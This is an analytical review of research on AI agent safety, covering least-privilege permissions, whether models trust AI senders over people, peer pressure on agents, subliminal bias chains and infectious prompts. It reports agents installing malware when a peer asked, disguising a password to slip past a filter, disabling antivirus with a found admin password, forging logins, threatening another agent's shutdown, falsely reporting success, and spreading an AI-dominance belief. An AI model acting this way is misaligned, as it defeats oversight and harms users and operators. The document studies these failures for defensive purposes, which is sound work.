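Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that refusal is the wrong basis for making actions safe. A model can prevent the harm of disinformation by refusing to write it, because the harm is in the text. But when a model deletes a user's account, the harm depends on whether anyone authorized the deletion, and the command is the same in both cases.

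They propose three conditions for a good action. It must do what the user wants, not be controlled by an attacker, and stay within the authority the user granted. The last condition is auth(a) ⊆ A, where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is all the authority the user granted. A test that records only refusals would give the same score to an agent that opened one folder and an agent that opened the whole account to do the same job.

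Their remedy is least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should get only the access its task requires. Software outside the model holds the list of permissions and checks every proposed call, which it can allow, narrow or refer to a person.

Li and Zhao also make two testable claims. The first is that safety training can make an agent less safe. They cite a model that was trained to resist prompt injection but deleted an account when an injected instruction presented the deletion as a quality test. It complied with 78 percent of such attacks, whereas the model without this training refused. This shows that such training can backfire, but not how often other kinds of safety training do.

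Chat training has made some models' actions safer. The other claim, that training cannot do this because the text a model reads contains neither the user's true intent nor the authority granted, is therefore too strong. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless replies, none of which contained tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which still used the tool for at least 94.9 percent of harmless requests. The other four became less useful or stopped working properly, and each model had only one training run. Chat training also changed actions in Anthropic's work with advice about ethical dilemmas.

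Models sometimes break rules even when they have the information they need to follow them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. Llama 3.1 never advised breaking these rules in chat, but with tools it broke them in up to 85 percent of runs, depending on the type of scenario. Chat was an easier test because no money could move there, but the model with tools still broke a limit stated in its prompt.

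One of their examples also shows how hard it is to write good limits. When a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction, the model refused in chat, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000. Software that checked each transfer separately against the limit would have approved both.

Limits enforced outside the model reduce damage. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tests with and without software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With neutral prompts, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7, with the other models in between. The models tried forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. An agent that keeps trying may find an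 action that the software's rules don't cover.

A model can also rely too heavily on such limits. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and decided not to help with it, but then chose to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission." It requested four passwords and access keys. The software blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

Models still need to refuse harmful requests because permissions cannot stop an agent from doing harm through actions it is allowed to take, such as sending an abusive message when it has permission to send mail. Permissions also become harder to set when agents delegate. Suppose a user lets an orchestrator read a folder of contracts and email a client, and the orchestrator starts a subagent to summarize the contracts. If the subagent inherits both permissions, an instruction hidden in a contract could cause it to email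 the files out, even though its task never required email. Li and Zhao list how authority should pass to subagents as an open problem.

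## The same request from a person and from another model

The most direct way to test whether models are less cautious with other models than with people is to send the same request twice and change only the sender. Both senders need equal authority, because if the person is the user and the other model is a peer, a difference might only show that the tested model obeys users more than peers, as its developer intended. A fairer test would put both requests under the same role label and change one line, for example from "This request comes from a person on the release team" to "This request comes from an AI agent on the release team."

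Since every request appears in both versions, the researcher can compare decisions pair by pair. Let b be the number of requests that a model refuses only when the sender is an AI, and c the number it refuses only when the sender is a person. The direction of the changes is then

d = (b − c) / (b + c)

The measure d runs from −1, when every change favors the AI, to 1, when every change favors the person. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, a model refuses 60 only when they come from the AI and 20 only when they come from the person. Then d is 0.5, which sounds large, but the two refusal rates differ by just 4 percentage points, so a reader needs both figures.

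Leaving out the label would not always hide the sender, because a model may recognize another model's writing. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models which model family had produced a given answer. The models were best at recognizing their own family. They also identified models released before their own training data ended more accurately (33.8 percent correct) than newer ones (14.9 percent). A thorough test would therefore include requests written by people and requests written by models, and send each one twice, labeled once as coming from a person and once as coming from a model.

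Very few published experiments change only whether a request comes from a person or a model. The two closest point in opposite directions.

### Two close comparisons

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. In one request, a recent graduate wants sole control over the terms of access to a national archive, which its contributors now decide by vote. In the paired version, the user is a newly deployed AI research agent and the rest of the request is the same. The test used 504 such pairs, plus 192 pairs of control requests that shift no power but that a cautious assistant might still decline, such as requests for dark fiction or an explanation of how a scam works.

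The models refused the AI more often than the person in every category. The odds of refusal were 2.01 to 2.24 times as high for the AI on the three kinds of power request, and 1.43 times as high on the controls. Doubling the odds would raise a 10 percent chance of refusal to about 18 percent, and multiplying them by 1.43 would raise it to about 14 percent. When the sender changed a model's decision on a power request, the change was toward refusing the AI 71 to 76 percent of the time.

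In the power requests, however, the consequences change along with the sender. A model could reasonably object to giving an AI agent sole control of an archive, but not to giving a graduate the same control, without trusting AI senders less in general. The control requests are better evidence of general distrust because nobody gains or loses power. The models refused the AI more often on those too, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.19, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for the power requests). More capable models also showed a larger gap on the power requests, but there was no clear trend on the controls.

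Martorell and colleagues judged a single reply to each request, gave the models no tools and switched off their reasoning. They also left out requests that involved harmful or illegal means, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would help another model write malware. They point out that if models refuse requests from AIs more often than requests from people, an AI agent has an incentive to pose as a person.

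El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, found that models were less cautious when told their reply would go to an AI. They gave four models made-up private records, a policy on handling them, and requests designed to draw the data out. They used one sentence to tell the model whether its reply would go to a person using a secure portal or to an automated agent in a larger system. The models replied in ordinary text or in JSON, a format of named fields that programs can easily read. The table gives the share of replies that leaked private data.

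| Model | Text, to a person | Text, to an agent | Change in points | JSON, to a person | JSON, to an agent | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | 91.0% | +23.0 | 69.4% | 59.9% | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 95.5% | +12.6 | 91.4% | 90.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | 96.4% | +7.2 | 80.2% | 90.5% | +10.3 |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | 96.5% | +2.5 | 90.0% | 92.5% | +2.5 |

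In text, every model leaked more often to the agent than to a person, and the average rose from 83.3 to 94.8 percent. In JSON, the average rose only from 82.6 to 83.1 percent because differences between the models offset each other. Claude leaked about 10 points more often to the agent, while Llama leaked almost 10 points less often. The rates are high because the requests were adversarial. With ordinary requests, the models leaked 12 percent of the time.

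A further experiment with GPT-4o casts doubt on whether the increase occurred because the recipient was an AI. El Yagoubi and colleagues added a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data system. GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 private fields to the ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Three quarters of the increase thus appeared with a human recipient, and the remaining difference between engineer and agent was small enough to be due to chance. A controlled test on Llama found no clear effect, despite the model's 23-point increase in the main experiment.

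The models in this study are much older than current ones, which might explain part of the disagreement with *PowerBench*. The AI's role also differs between the two, since in *PowerBench* it requests something for its own benefit, while in the privacy experiment it is a component that would normally receive data. The label "AI agent" may make the first request look more suspicious and the second more routine. If so, models have no fixed level of trust in other models, and the label's effect depends on what it implies about the purpose of the request. A study could test this by sending the same request for private data from an agent that would use it for itself and from one that processes records for a hospital.

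### When another agent passes on a malicious command

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that models which resist a malicious command from other sources will run it when it comes from another model. They gave 18 models access to a computer terminal and tried three ways of getting them to install malware. In the direct attack, the command was in the user's message. In the document attack, it was hidden in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the peer attack, one agent retrieved the file and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

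The direct attack worked on 94.4 percent of the models, the document attack on 83.3 percent and the peer attack on all of them. A model counted as vulnerable if even one of six versions of the attack worked. Fifteen of the 18 models failed all three tests. Of the other three, Llama 4 resisted the direct and document attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B resisted only the document attack. All three ran the malware when another agent asked.

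The comparison between a user and a peer thus depends on Llama 4 alone. The comparison between a document and a peer depends on three models, and all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go up or down. The success rates for single versions of the attack are stronger evidence, and they indicate that the peer attack was probably more effective. The most effective version worked on every model in the peer attack but in only 85.2 percent of cases across all three attacks, which implies an average of about 78 percent in the other two.

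That still doesn't show that the models trusted the sender more, because other things differed too:

- The agent with the terminal had a system prompt explaining that other agents invoke it to complete specific operations. In the direct attack, the prompt instead mentioned requests from users.
- In the document attack, the agent had a user's question to answer and came across the command along the way. In the peer attack, the command was the job it had been given.
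- The first agent stood between the hidden text and the agent that ran it, and could have reworded the command or removed suspicious text around it.

Lupinacci and colleagues kept each agent's internal structure the same and argue that this isolates trust between agents as the cause. This rules out some explanations, such as a difference in tools, but not these three. In the direct attack, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway, so running a command doesn't show that a model trusts the sender.

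The researchers could resend the exact message that the second agent received, this time with a system prompt explaining that human operators invoke the agent. If the agent ran the malware just as often, the likelier cause would be its role of carrying out tasks. If it refused more often, the claim about trust between models would be much stronger. As it stands, the experiment shows that a team of agents can carry out an attack that some of the same models would block when working alone.

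### Friends, coworkers and roommates

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. In some runs, a person other than the user asked the agent to change something the user had specified, such as where to send a payment. The named sender made little difference. Agents complied in 39.3 percent of runs when the request came from a roommate, 40.3 percent for family, 43.5 percent for a coworker or manager, 43.6 percent for other contacts and 47.8 percent for a friend.

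All of these senders are people. Lia and Roy Dipta leave requests from other AI agents to future work, so their results can't show whether agents treat people and models alike. The comparison among people is also rough, because each sender appeared in different tasks, with 89 scenarios for family members and only 14 for roommates. Easier or harder requests could hide a real difference between senders.

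The type of request mattered far more. Models failed an average of 42.2 percent of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when messages changed a detail of the task, and 9.7 percent when planted text asked for an unrelated action. Part of this gap arose because agents read the unrelated text less often. But in runs that combined several problems, agents that had read the request still followed it 46.2 percent of the time if it changed the task and 19.5 percent if it asked for an unrelated action.

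In one task from a smaller test, the agent has to refund a friend who overpaid for a meal, but a note on the friend's payment asks for the refund to go to a sister's account instead. Across ten tasks of this sort, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the note in 34 of 40 runs. When a note in the same place asked for something unrelated to the task, the model never did it.

The agents complied about as often when the stakes were higher, following 44.8 percent of requests that moved money or sent credentials and 45.9 percent of those that changed something reversible. In 53.1 percent of the runs where an agent read the message, it followed the request and then told the user that the task had succeeded. Only 1.7 percent of those runs ended with the agent stopping and saying it could not finish, though the system prompt had told it never to ask anyone for confirmation. Compliance varied widely by model,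 from 29 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 73 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These findings seem to conflict with the malware experiment, where the source of the command appeared to matter a great deal. One explanation for both results is that agents may follow requests that look like part of their job and pay less attention to who sent them. A command from an orchestrator is the whole job. A friend's new account number looks like a correction to the job, while an unrelated payment looks like an interruption. On this view, working with other models makes an agent less cautious mainly because requests within a team arrive as tasks.

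Because none of the senders was an AI, the results are also consistent with a less reassuring explanation, that agents may treat all people without authority alike but trust other models more. Adding an AI agent to the list of senders and rotating every sender through the same tasks would distinguish the two explanations.

### Higher and lower rank

The effect of rank can be tested without any person in the exchange. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One model then made a request that the other should refuse. Some requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke.

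All six models complied 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the requester had the higher rank. Compliance rose from 6.1 to 9.8 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 5.2 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5. In separate conversations where one model tried to change the other's mind, higher-ranking models succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 points more often. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes this to models copying what happens in the human conversations they learn from.

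However, swapping the jobs also changes the role of the model under test, which is a teacher when the principal asks and a principal when the teacher asks. The model may be deferring to a senior sender, or it may be playing a subordinate who does as told. Giving a model in the teacher role the same request from a principal, another teacher and a student would separate these explanations. The study also can't show how models treat AI senders, because all the characters were human.

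The size of the gap is also uncertain. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, and human annotators agreed with such judgments about 80 percent of the time. Random errors would not create a gap in the same direction for all six models, but a judge influenced by rank could.

Larger models within a family generally showed a smaller gap. For example, the gap was 3.3 points for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and disappeared for one with 24 billion. Prompting also nearly removed the gap in GPT-5. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect to the model and told it to avoid it, compliance fell to 0.3 percent with higher-ranking requesters and 0.2 percent with lower-ranking ones. Since compliance fell for both groups, the prompt probably worked partly as a general reminder to refuse.

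*Belief in Authority* (2026) studied agents that discuss a question before reaching a judgment, and found that role labels influenced the outcome even when the content of the conversation was controlled. Labels implying expertise or personal standing had more influence than those implying formal power. Agents with these more influential labels mostly kept their positions, and the others moved toward them. If the same applies to harmful requests, a peer introduced as a security expert could be harder to refuse than one introduced as a manager, but the experiment concerned opinions rather than refusals.

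### Trust as a number

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treated trust as an adjustable setting. One agent held sensitive information, and another asked for help with a task that needed only part of it. For example, a project manager might need a team's total payroll but not each person's salary. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios.

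Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the final output contained more than the task required. These are the rates when the agents ran on AgentScope, one of three software frameworks in the study:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

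To measure how sensitive a model is to the setting, Xu and colleagues used the variance of its three rates, which they call authorization drift. With equal weights, this is

AD = [(E₀.₁ − Ē)² + (E₀.₅ − Ē)² + (E₀.₉ − Ē)²] / 3

where E is the over-exposure rate at each level of trust and Ē is their average. Llama's average is 0.327, which gives a drift of 0.078, about three times GPT's 0.024. Low drift does not mean that a system is safe. When DeepSeek ran on another framework, AutoGen, its drift was only 0.007, but it exposed too much in 38 percent of conversations even at the lowest trust.

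The rise with trust was partly built into the experiment, because a higher trust value directly loosened the agent's rules for refusing and let it give more detail. The results therefore show what happens when a designer loosens those rules, and how much the effect varies between models. They don't show that models become more trusting on their own. No human sender took part, so the results also don't show whether models trust other models more than people.

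The study also reports that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks, which would give designers a reason to accept the risk. But the success rates it gives for Llama, 0.05 at low trust and 0.71 at high trust, are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, so the claim about task success has little support.

The agents exposed too much information in 41 percent of conversations with urgent or unexpected requests, compared with 20 percent when someone tried to impersonate another party. Agents may be more likely to grant a request that looks like a colleague's emergency than one that looks like an attack. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents reduced Llama's exposure rate at the highest trust level from 71 to 38 percent, but raised it at the lowest trust level from 5 to 15 percent. The researchers attribute that increase to the extra messages the agents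 had to exchange.

### Models in charge of other models

Rank can also affect the agent that makes a request. Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*, put six models in a simulated office where each needed a small piece of work from another agent, Atlas, which always politely declined. The model could ask again, report failure or claim that the work was done. Its instructions did not tell it to apply pressure.

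When the model was described as a peer, the four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. The two Claude models did so in 1 of 60. The scenario may have encouraged these threats, since Atlas would be shut down if it failed to deliver and a threat could partly repeat that fact. But the Claude models had the same scenario and mostly reworded their requests.

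Woodward and colleagues then changed the model's rank. When the four models did not see the scale used to score their behavior, they made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations as peers and 166 of 240 as managers. The increase appeared in all ten office tasks and in every model except Gemini, which already threatened Atlas in most conversations. The wording of the role changed how the models treated Atlas, even though the task and Atlas's refusal stayed the same. Explicitly instructing the models not to coerce Atlas eliminated these threats.

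The manager role may also have made the models more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Only DeepSeek's reasoning was fully visible, and it showed signs of this suspicion in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer. That difference could be due to chance. Still, DeepSeek tended to make threats in the conversations where it suspected a test, so some of the threats might have been a response to the artificial setting. Suspicion can't explain all of them, because DeepSeek made threats almost as often in the peer role, where it suspected a test less often.

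Grok and Gemini treated Atlas no more gently when it was a copy of the same model. But Atlas was never a person, so the study can't show whether the models would have threatened a human coworker as readily.

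## How peers change what a model will do

Peers can change what an agent does without giving it an order. The agent may see them break a rule, hear their reasons for breaking it, or gradually adopt a view that they keep repeating. To measure this effect, researchers need to know how often the agent would do the same thing without peer influence.

### Example and argument

*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an experiment at Check Point, a security company. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but one file it needed was in a folder that its instructions prohibited it from opening. It could follow the rules only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers scripted these updates, which let them change one thing at a time and run each version hundreds of times. They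 also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule roughly half the time, leaving room for the rate to rise or fall.

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction was gone and that several of them had read the file | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that three blocked tickets cost more than a brief look | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return an earlier favor | 17% | 33% |
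| One teammate changed its mind and opened the folder | 48% | 33% |
| Eight teammates changed their minds and opened the folder | 98% | 44% |

Direct arguments made the agent more careful, and it answered one by calling the rule "categorical." When teammates agreed with the rule and then broke it, the agent became much more likely to break it too, even though the teammates gave no reasons and made no requests.

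The teammates who insisted that the restriction was gone also claimed to have read the file, so the difference is not simply between what teammates say and the example they set. An insistent claim of permission may look like a jailbreak in a way that a quiet change of mind does not. Or a teammate who took the rule seriously and then broke it may seem to have found a good reason. Having some teammates open the folder without first agreeing to the rule would help separate these explanations.

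The effect also seems to grow with each additional teammate. One reversal multiplied the odds of a violation by about 1.9. Eight multiplied them by about 62, equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 for each reversal. However, the two results come from different versions of the test, and they don't rule out a sudden jump at some number in between.

In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behavior as a reason, so a developer who relied on its explanations would have missed the cause. However, one of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did cite its peers in its reasoning.

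This experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that a group can weaken an agent's caution, because the task and the rule stayed the same while the teammates' behavior changed. But it tested only one model in one scenario. It also didn't compare AI teammates with human ones, so the agent might have followed humans just as readily.

### A reviewer that gave in

Agents sometimes persuaded other agents in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), a report from Irregular, a lab that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave agents routine office work there. The agents ran on public models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*.

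In one scenario, an agent called the Author turned a technical document into a LinkedIn post, and a second agent, the Reviewer, checked and submitted it. A malicious user asked for the post to include the document's login details and falsely claimed that management had approved this. The Reviewer refused to publish a password. The Author replied that the decision was a business matter "above our pay grade," and the Reviewer then agreed to publish it.

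A filter then blocked the post. In most runs the Reviewer stopped there, but in some the two agents worked together to disguise the password. They presented it as a report number, spelled it out letter by letter and, in rare cases, encoded it in invisible characters.

Irregular states that the agents refused the task in most runs but gives no rates. It describes several instances of one agent persuading another to do something malicious in its full report, but mentions one in its summary. If the Author succeeded in, for example, one run out of ten, the result would be similar to Check Point's, where the agent still broke the rule in 9 to 17 percent of runs after receiving arguments for doing so.

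The prompts also made the Reviewer easier to persuade. Its instructions were to accept posts "without too much critique" because the Author was exceptional, and to make sure every requested detail was present. The Author's instructions were never to stop before the post was online. A test that gave one agent both jobs and the same false claim of approval would show how much the conversation between the two agents added.

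That comparison matters because an agent can bypass security without a peer to persuade it. In a second MegaCorp scenario, an agent working alone found an administrator's password and used it to turn off virus protection that had blocked a download. In a third, an agent told its lead agent that it could not open a restricted page. The lead agent ordered it to try every exploit, and the agent then forged an administrator's login. The lead agent had been prompted not to take no for an answer, so this was closer to a manager giving orders than to peer influence.

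Anderson cites research by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Irregular's scenarios don't include this kind of comparison between a group and a single agent.

### How one stubborn agent moves a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe persuasion among agents with a formula that social scientists developed for groups of people, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In each round, an agent's new view is a mix of the view it started with, its current view and the views of its neighbors:

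b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ w_ij b_j(t)]

In this formula, b_i(t) is the probability that agent i gives to some answer after round t, and s_i is the probability it gave before any discussion. Stubbornness, γ_i, is how strongly the agent holds to s_i, while α_i is how strongly it keeps its current view when it receives other agents' answers. The sum runs over agent i's neighbors, and w_ij is how much agent i trusts neighbor j. Each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

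Suppose three agents are discussing whether a backup is safe to delete, and it isn't. Agent A starts out giving a probability of 0.1 to the wrong answer, that it is safe, and agent B gives it 0.3. Agent C is certain of the wrong answer and never changes its mind. A and B each have a stubbornness of 0.2 and an α of 0.5, and they divide their trust equally between the other two agents. After the first round, A's view is

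0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1)] = 0.32

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Eventually | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1 |

After four rounds, A and B both think the backup is probably safe to delete. C influences A directly and also through B, whose view has moved. If A and B had no stubbornness, both would eventually become certain of the wrong answer. With a stubbornness of 0.5, they would settle at 0.30 and 0.42. Reducing their trust in C from 0.5 to 0.1 would have a similar effect, leaving them at 0.31 and 0.35.

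An attacker's position in the group also matters. In the formula, the share of an agent's final view that comes from other agents is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

For A and B, this is two thirds. Suppose the attacker is a hub, meaning that the other agents hear only from it. Its share of the influence on the group's average view is then 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of agents. With ψ at two thirds, the attacker's share is 72 percent in a group of six and 67 percent in a group of 100. If every agent instead hears every other and trusts them all equally, the attacker's share falls from 40 percent in a group of six to 3 percent in a group of 100. Adding agents therefore does little to protect a team from a bad orchestrator, because the orchestrator is often the hub.

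Abedini and colleagues tested this on six models, using 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. The attacker's prompt gave it a random wrong answer to defend for ten rounds. The researchers counted how often agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, on questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. As the formula predicts, in groups of six this happened most often with the attacker at the hub (65 percent), less often when all the agents could talk to one another (33 percent), and least often when the attacker could talk only to a hub that was not malicious (24 percent).

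The formula also fitted the agents' reported probabilities well, accounting for 85 to 98 percent of their variation, depending on the model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it to data up to round seven and used it to predict the last three rounds, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. These groups usually settled within ten rounds, though, so the last three may have been easy to predict. Comparing the formula with a forecast of no change after round seven would show how much it adds.

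### A defense based on trust

If the formula is right, lowering a group's trust in unreliable agents should help protect it. Abedini and colleagues had a central system test the agents on questions with known answers and attach a trust score to each agent's messages. The other agents' prompts told them to give more weight to messages with high scores. One version set the scores with ten warm-up questions and then froze them. Another updated the scores using a random fifth of the main questions, and a third combined the warm-up with these updates.

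The researchers then tried an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust. The table gives the share of agents that the attacker moved from the right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No defense | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust | Both, attacker earns trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
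| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up helped every model, and random updates helped all but MiniMax. But an attacker that had earned a high score did far more damage than it could have with no defense, because the defense presented it to the other agents as trustworthy. Later score updates undid much of this damage, though three of the five models still did worse than with no defense. The attacker in this test knew which questions were part of the warm-up, but a real attacker might not.

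The defense also needs questions with known answers, which are harder to find when the issue is whether an agent should break a rule. The experiments measured wrong answers rather than refusals, and Check Point's results suggest that the formula would need changes to describe refusals. The formula's trust weights are never negative, so a peer can only pull an agent toward the peer's own view. But the finance agent moved away from its teammates' view when they argued for breaking the rule.

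### A preference that passes through a number

An agent may even pick up a tendency that no one mentions. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, which biases a model with text that has no apparent connection to the bias. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal. They found such links by trying every three-digit number.

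The researchers then arranged six copies of the model in a chain. They instructed the first agent in its system prompt to favor a number, and a user asked it to spread its love of that number. It wrote to the second agent, the second wrote to the third, and so on. Afterward, they asked each agent for its favorite animal 200 times. They discarded the less than 1 percent of conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

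Talking about any number could change the answers, so the fairest comparison is with random numbers. On average, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent name a lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The ratio fell to 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the sixth. The sixth agent showed a clear effect for only three of the ten animals.

To look for more harmful effects, Weckbecker and colleagues used three agents and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had made a single agent less truthful with numbers that had made it more truthful. Accuracy differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. These differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small.

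The conversation itself lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The model answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly with a neutral prompt, but after the conversations the third agent averaged about 74 percent with either kind of number. The conference version of *Thought Virus* has a more modest title, which replaces "viral misalignment" with "spreading subliminal biases."

### Ideas that spread openly

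In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents state openly and try to pass on. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt with a belief to spread. This agent could only send messages. The researchers had another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt and kept the versions that spread the belief best. They counted an agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file.

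Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. In a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the first agent wrote to the others about whale culture and asked what they had recently discovered. Many soon adopted the cause and began writing software to translate whale calls. A belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

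The belief in AI dominance changed what the Gemini agents did as well as what they wrote. They abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and altered startup files so the message would persist. Agents that started out neutral also discussed converting or "purging" the others. More dangerous steps were rare, and an agent tried to contact the cloud system that hosted it in only 1 of 20 trials.

Much of this spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, far fewer adopted the belief. The researchers examined longer chains by having agents meet in pairs and then wiping their conversations, so a belief survived only if an agent had saved it in a file.

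Beliefs often changed as agents put them into their own words. A message about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. One about AI rights became a general appeal to treat other minds as real. Agents passed on the reworded messages just as successfully, but the original beliefs had mostly disappeared. An instruction to copy the text word for word preserved a belief most reliably, but it also turns the belief into an infectious prompt.

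The style of a message may matter too. The prompts that spread were full of language about resonance, consciousness and signals, but this came largely from the model that wrote them, whose first drafts used such language about as often. Removing this language made the harmful messages less effective on average. When the researchers strengthened the internal pattern associated with this style in two models, the models contacted other agents more often. That pattern may partly represent an explicit request to spread something, so the style alone might not be the cause.

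A short warning was the most effective defense. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, and this stopped nearly all transmission. It kept working when the researchers searched for new messages that could get past it. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message from its own files. But the test messages told agents to perform an action and copy the text, so the results don't show how well a warning works against an idea that spreads by persuasion alone.

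### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Anderson contrasts the two studies, describing the risks from openly spreading ideas as easy to mitigate for now and subliminal associations as much harder to filter or monitor. The results are compatible because Papadopoulos and colleagues measured whether agents took up a cause and kept promoting it, while Weckbecker and colleagues measured small changes in how a model answers questions. Those changes can occur without the model adopting any goal.

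The defenses differ for the same reason. An agent warned about self-spreading ideas can act on the warning if it recognizes such an idea, but nothing in a conversation about 613 reveals a connection to lions. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that their attack would therefore escape filters that look for harmful content. They measured how far the bias spread but did not test whether a filter could catch it. A monitor might still notice that several agents showed unusual enthusiasm for the same number.

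So far, there is less evidence of harm from the attack that is harder to detect. A change of less than one percentage point on a truthfulness test is weak evidence about whether an agent would help with malware. Researchers could test this by searching for numbers that make a model refuse less often, passing them along the same chain, and sending each agent harmful requests before and after. Repeating the test with a warning in the agents' instructions would show whether that defense works here too.

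Using different models in one team might limit the subliminal attack, since a number linked to lions in one model usually has no such link in another. Anderson similarly recommends that models monitoring agents ideally come from a different family than the agents they watch. Mixing models does not protect a team against an idea stated in plain English, because any model that can read the message could be persuaded by it.

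## Prompts that spread from agent to agent

An infectious prompt is an injected instruction, or an image with the same effect, that also gets the agent reading it to pass it on. For it to keep spreading, each new agent has to obey the text and save or repeat it, and another agent has to read the result. If any of these steps fails often enough, the infection dies out. Beliefs and habits can also spread among peers, as the enthusiasm for whales did, but that doesn't require a copied instruction.

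Infectious prompts also differ from a newer kind of computer worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new machine. An infectious prompt relies on actions that agents already have permission to take, such as sending mail or editing a file, so it doesn't need to break into anything.

### The first demonstrations

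In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an early example called Morris II, named after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages in a database and search it for related messages when they write a new email. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

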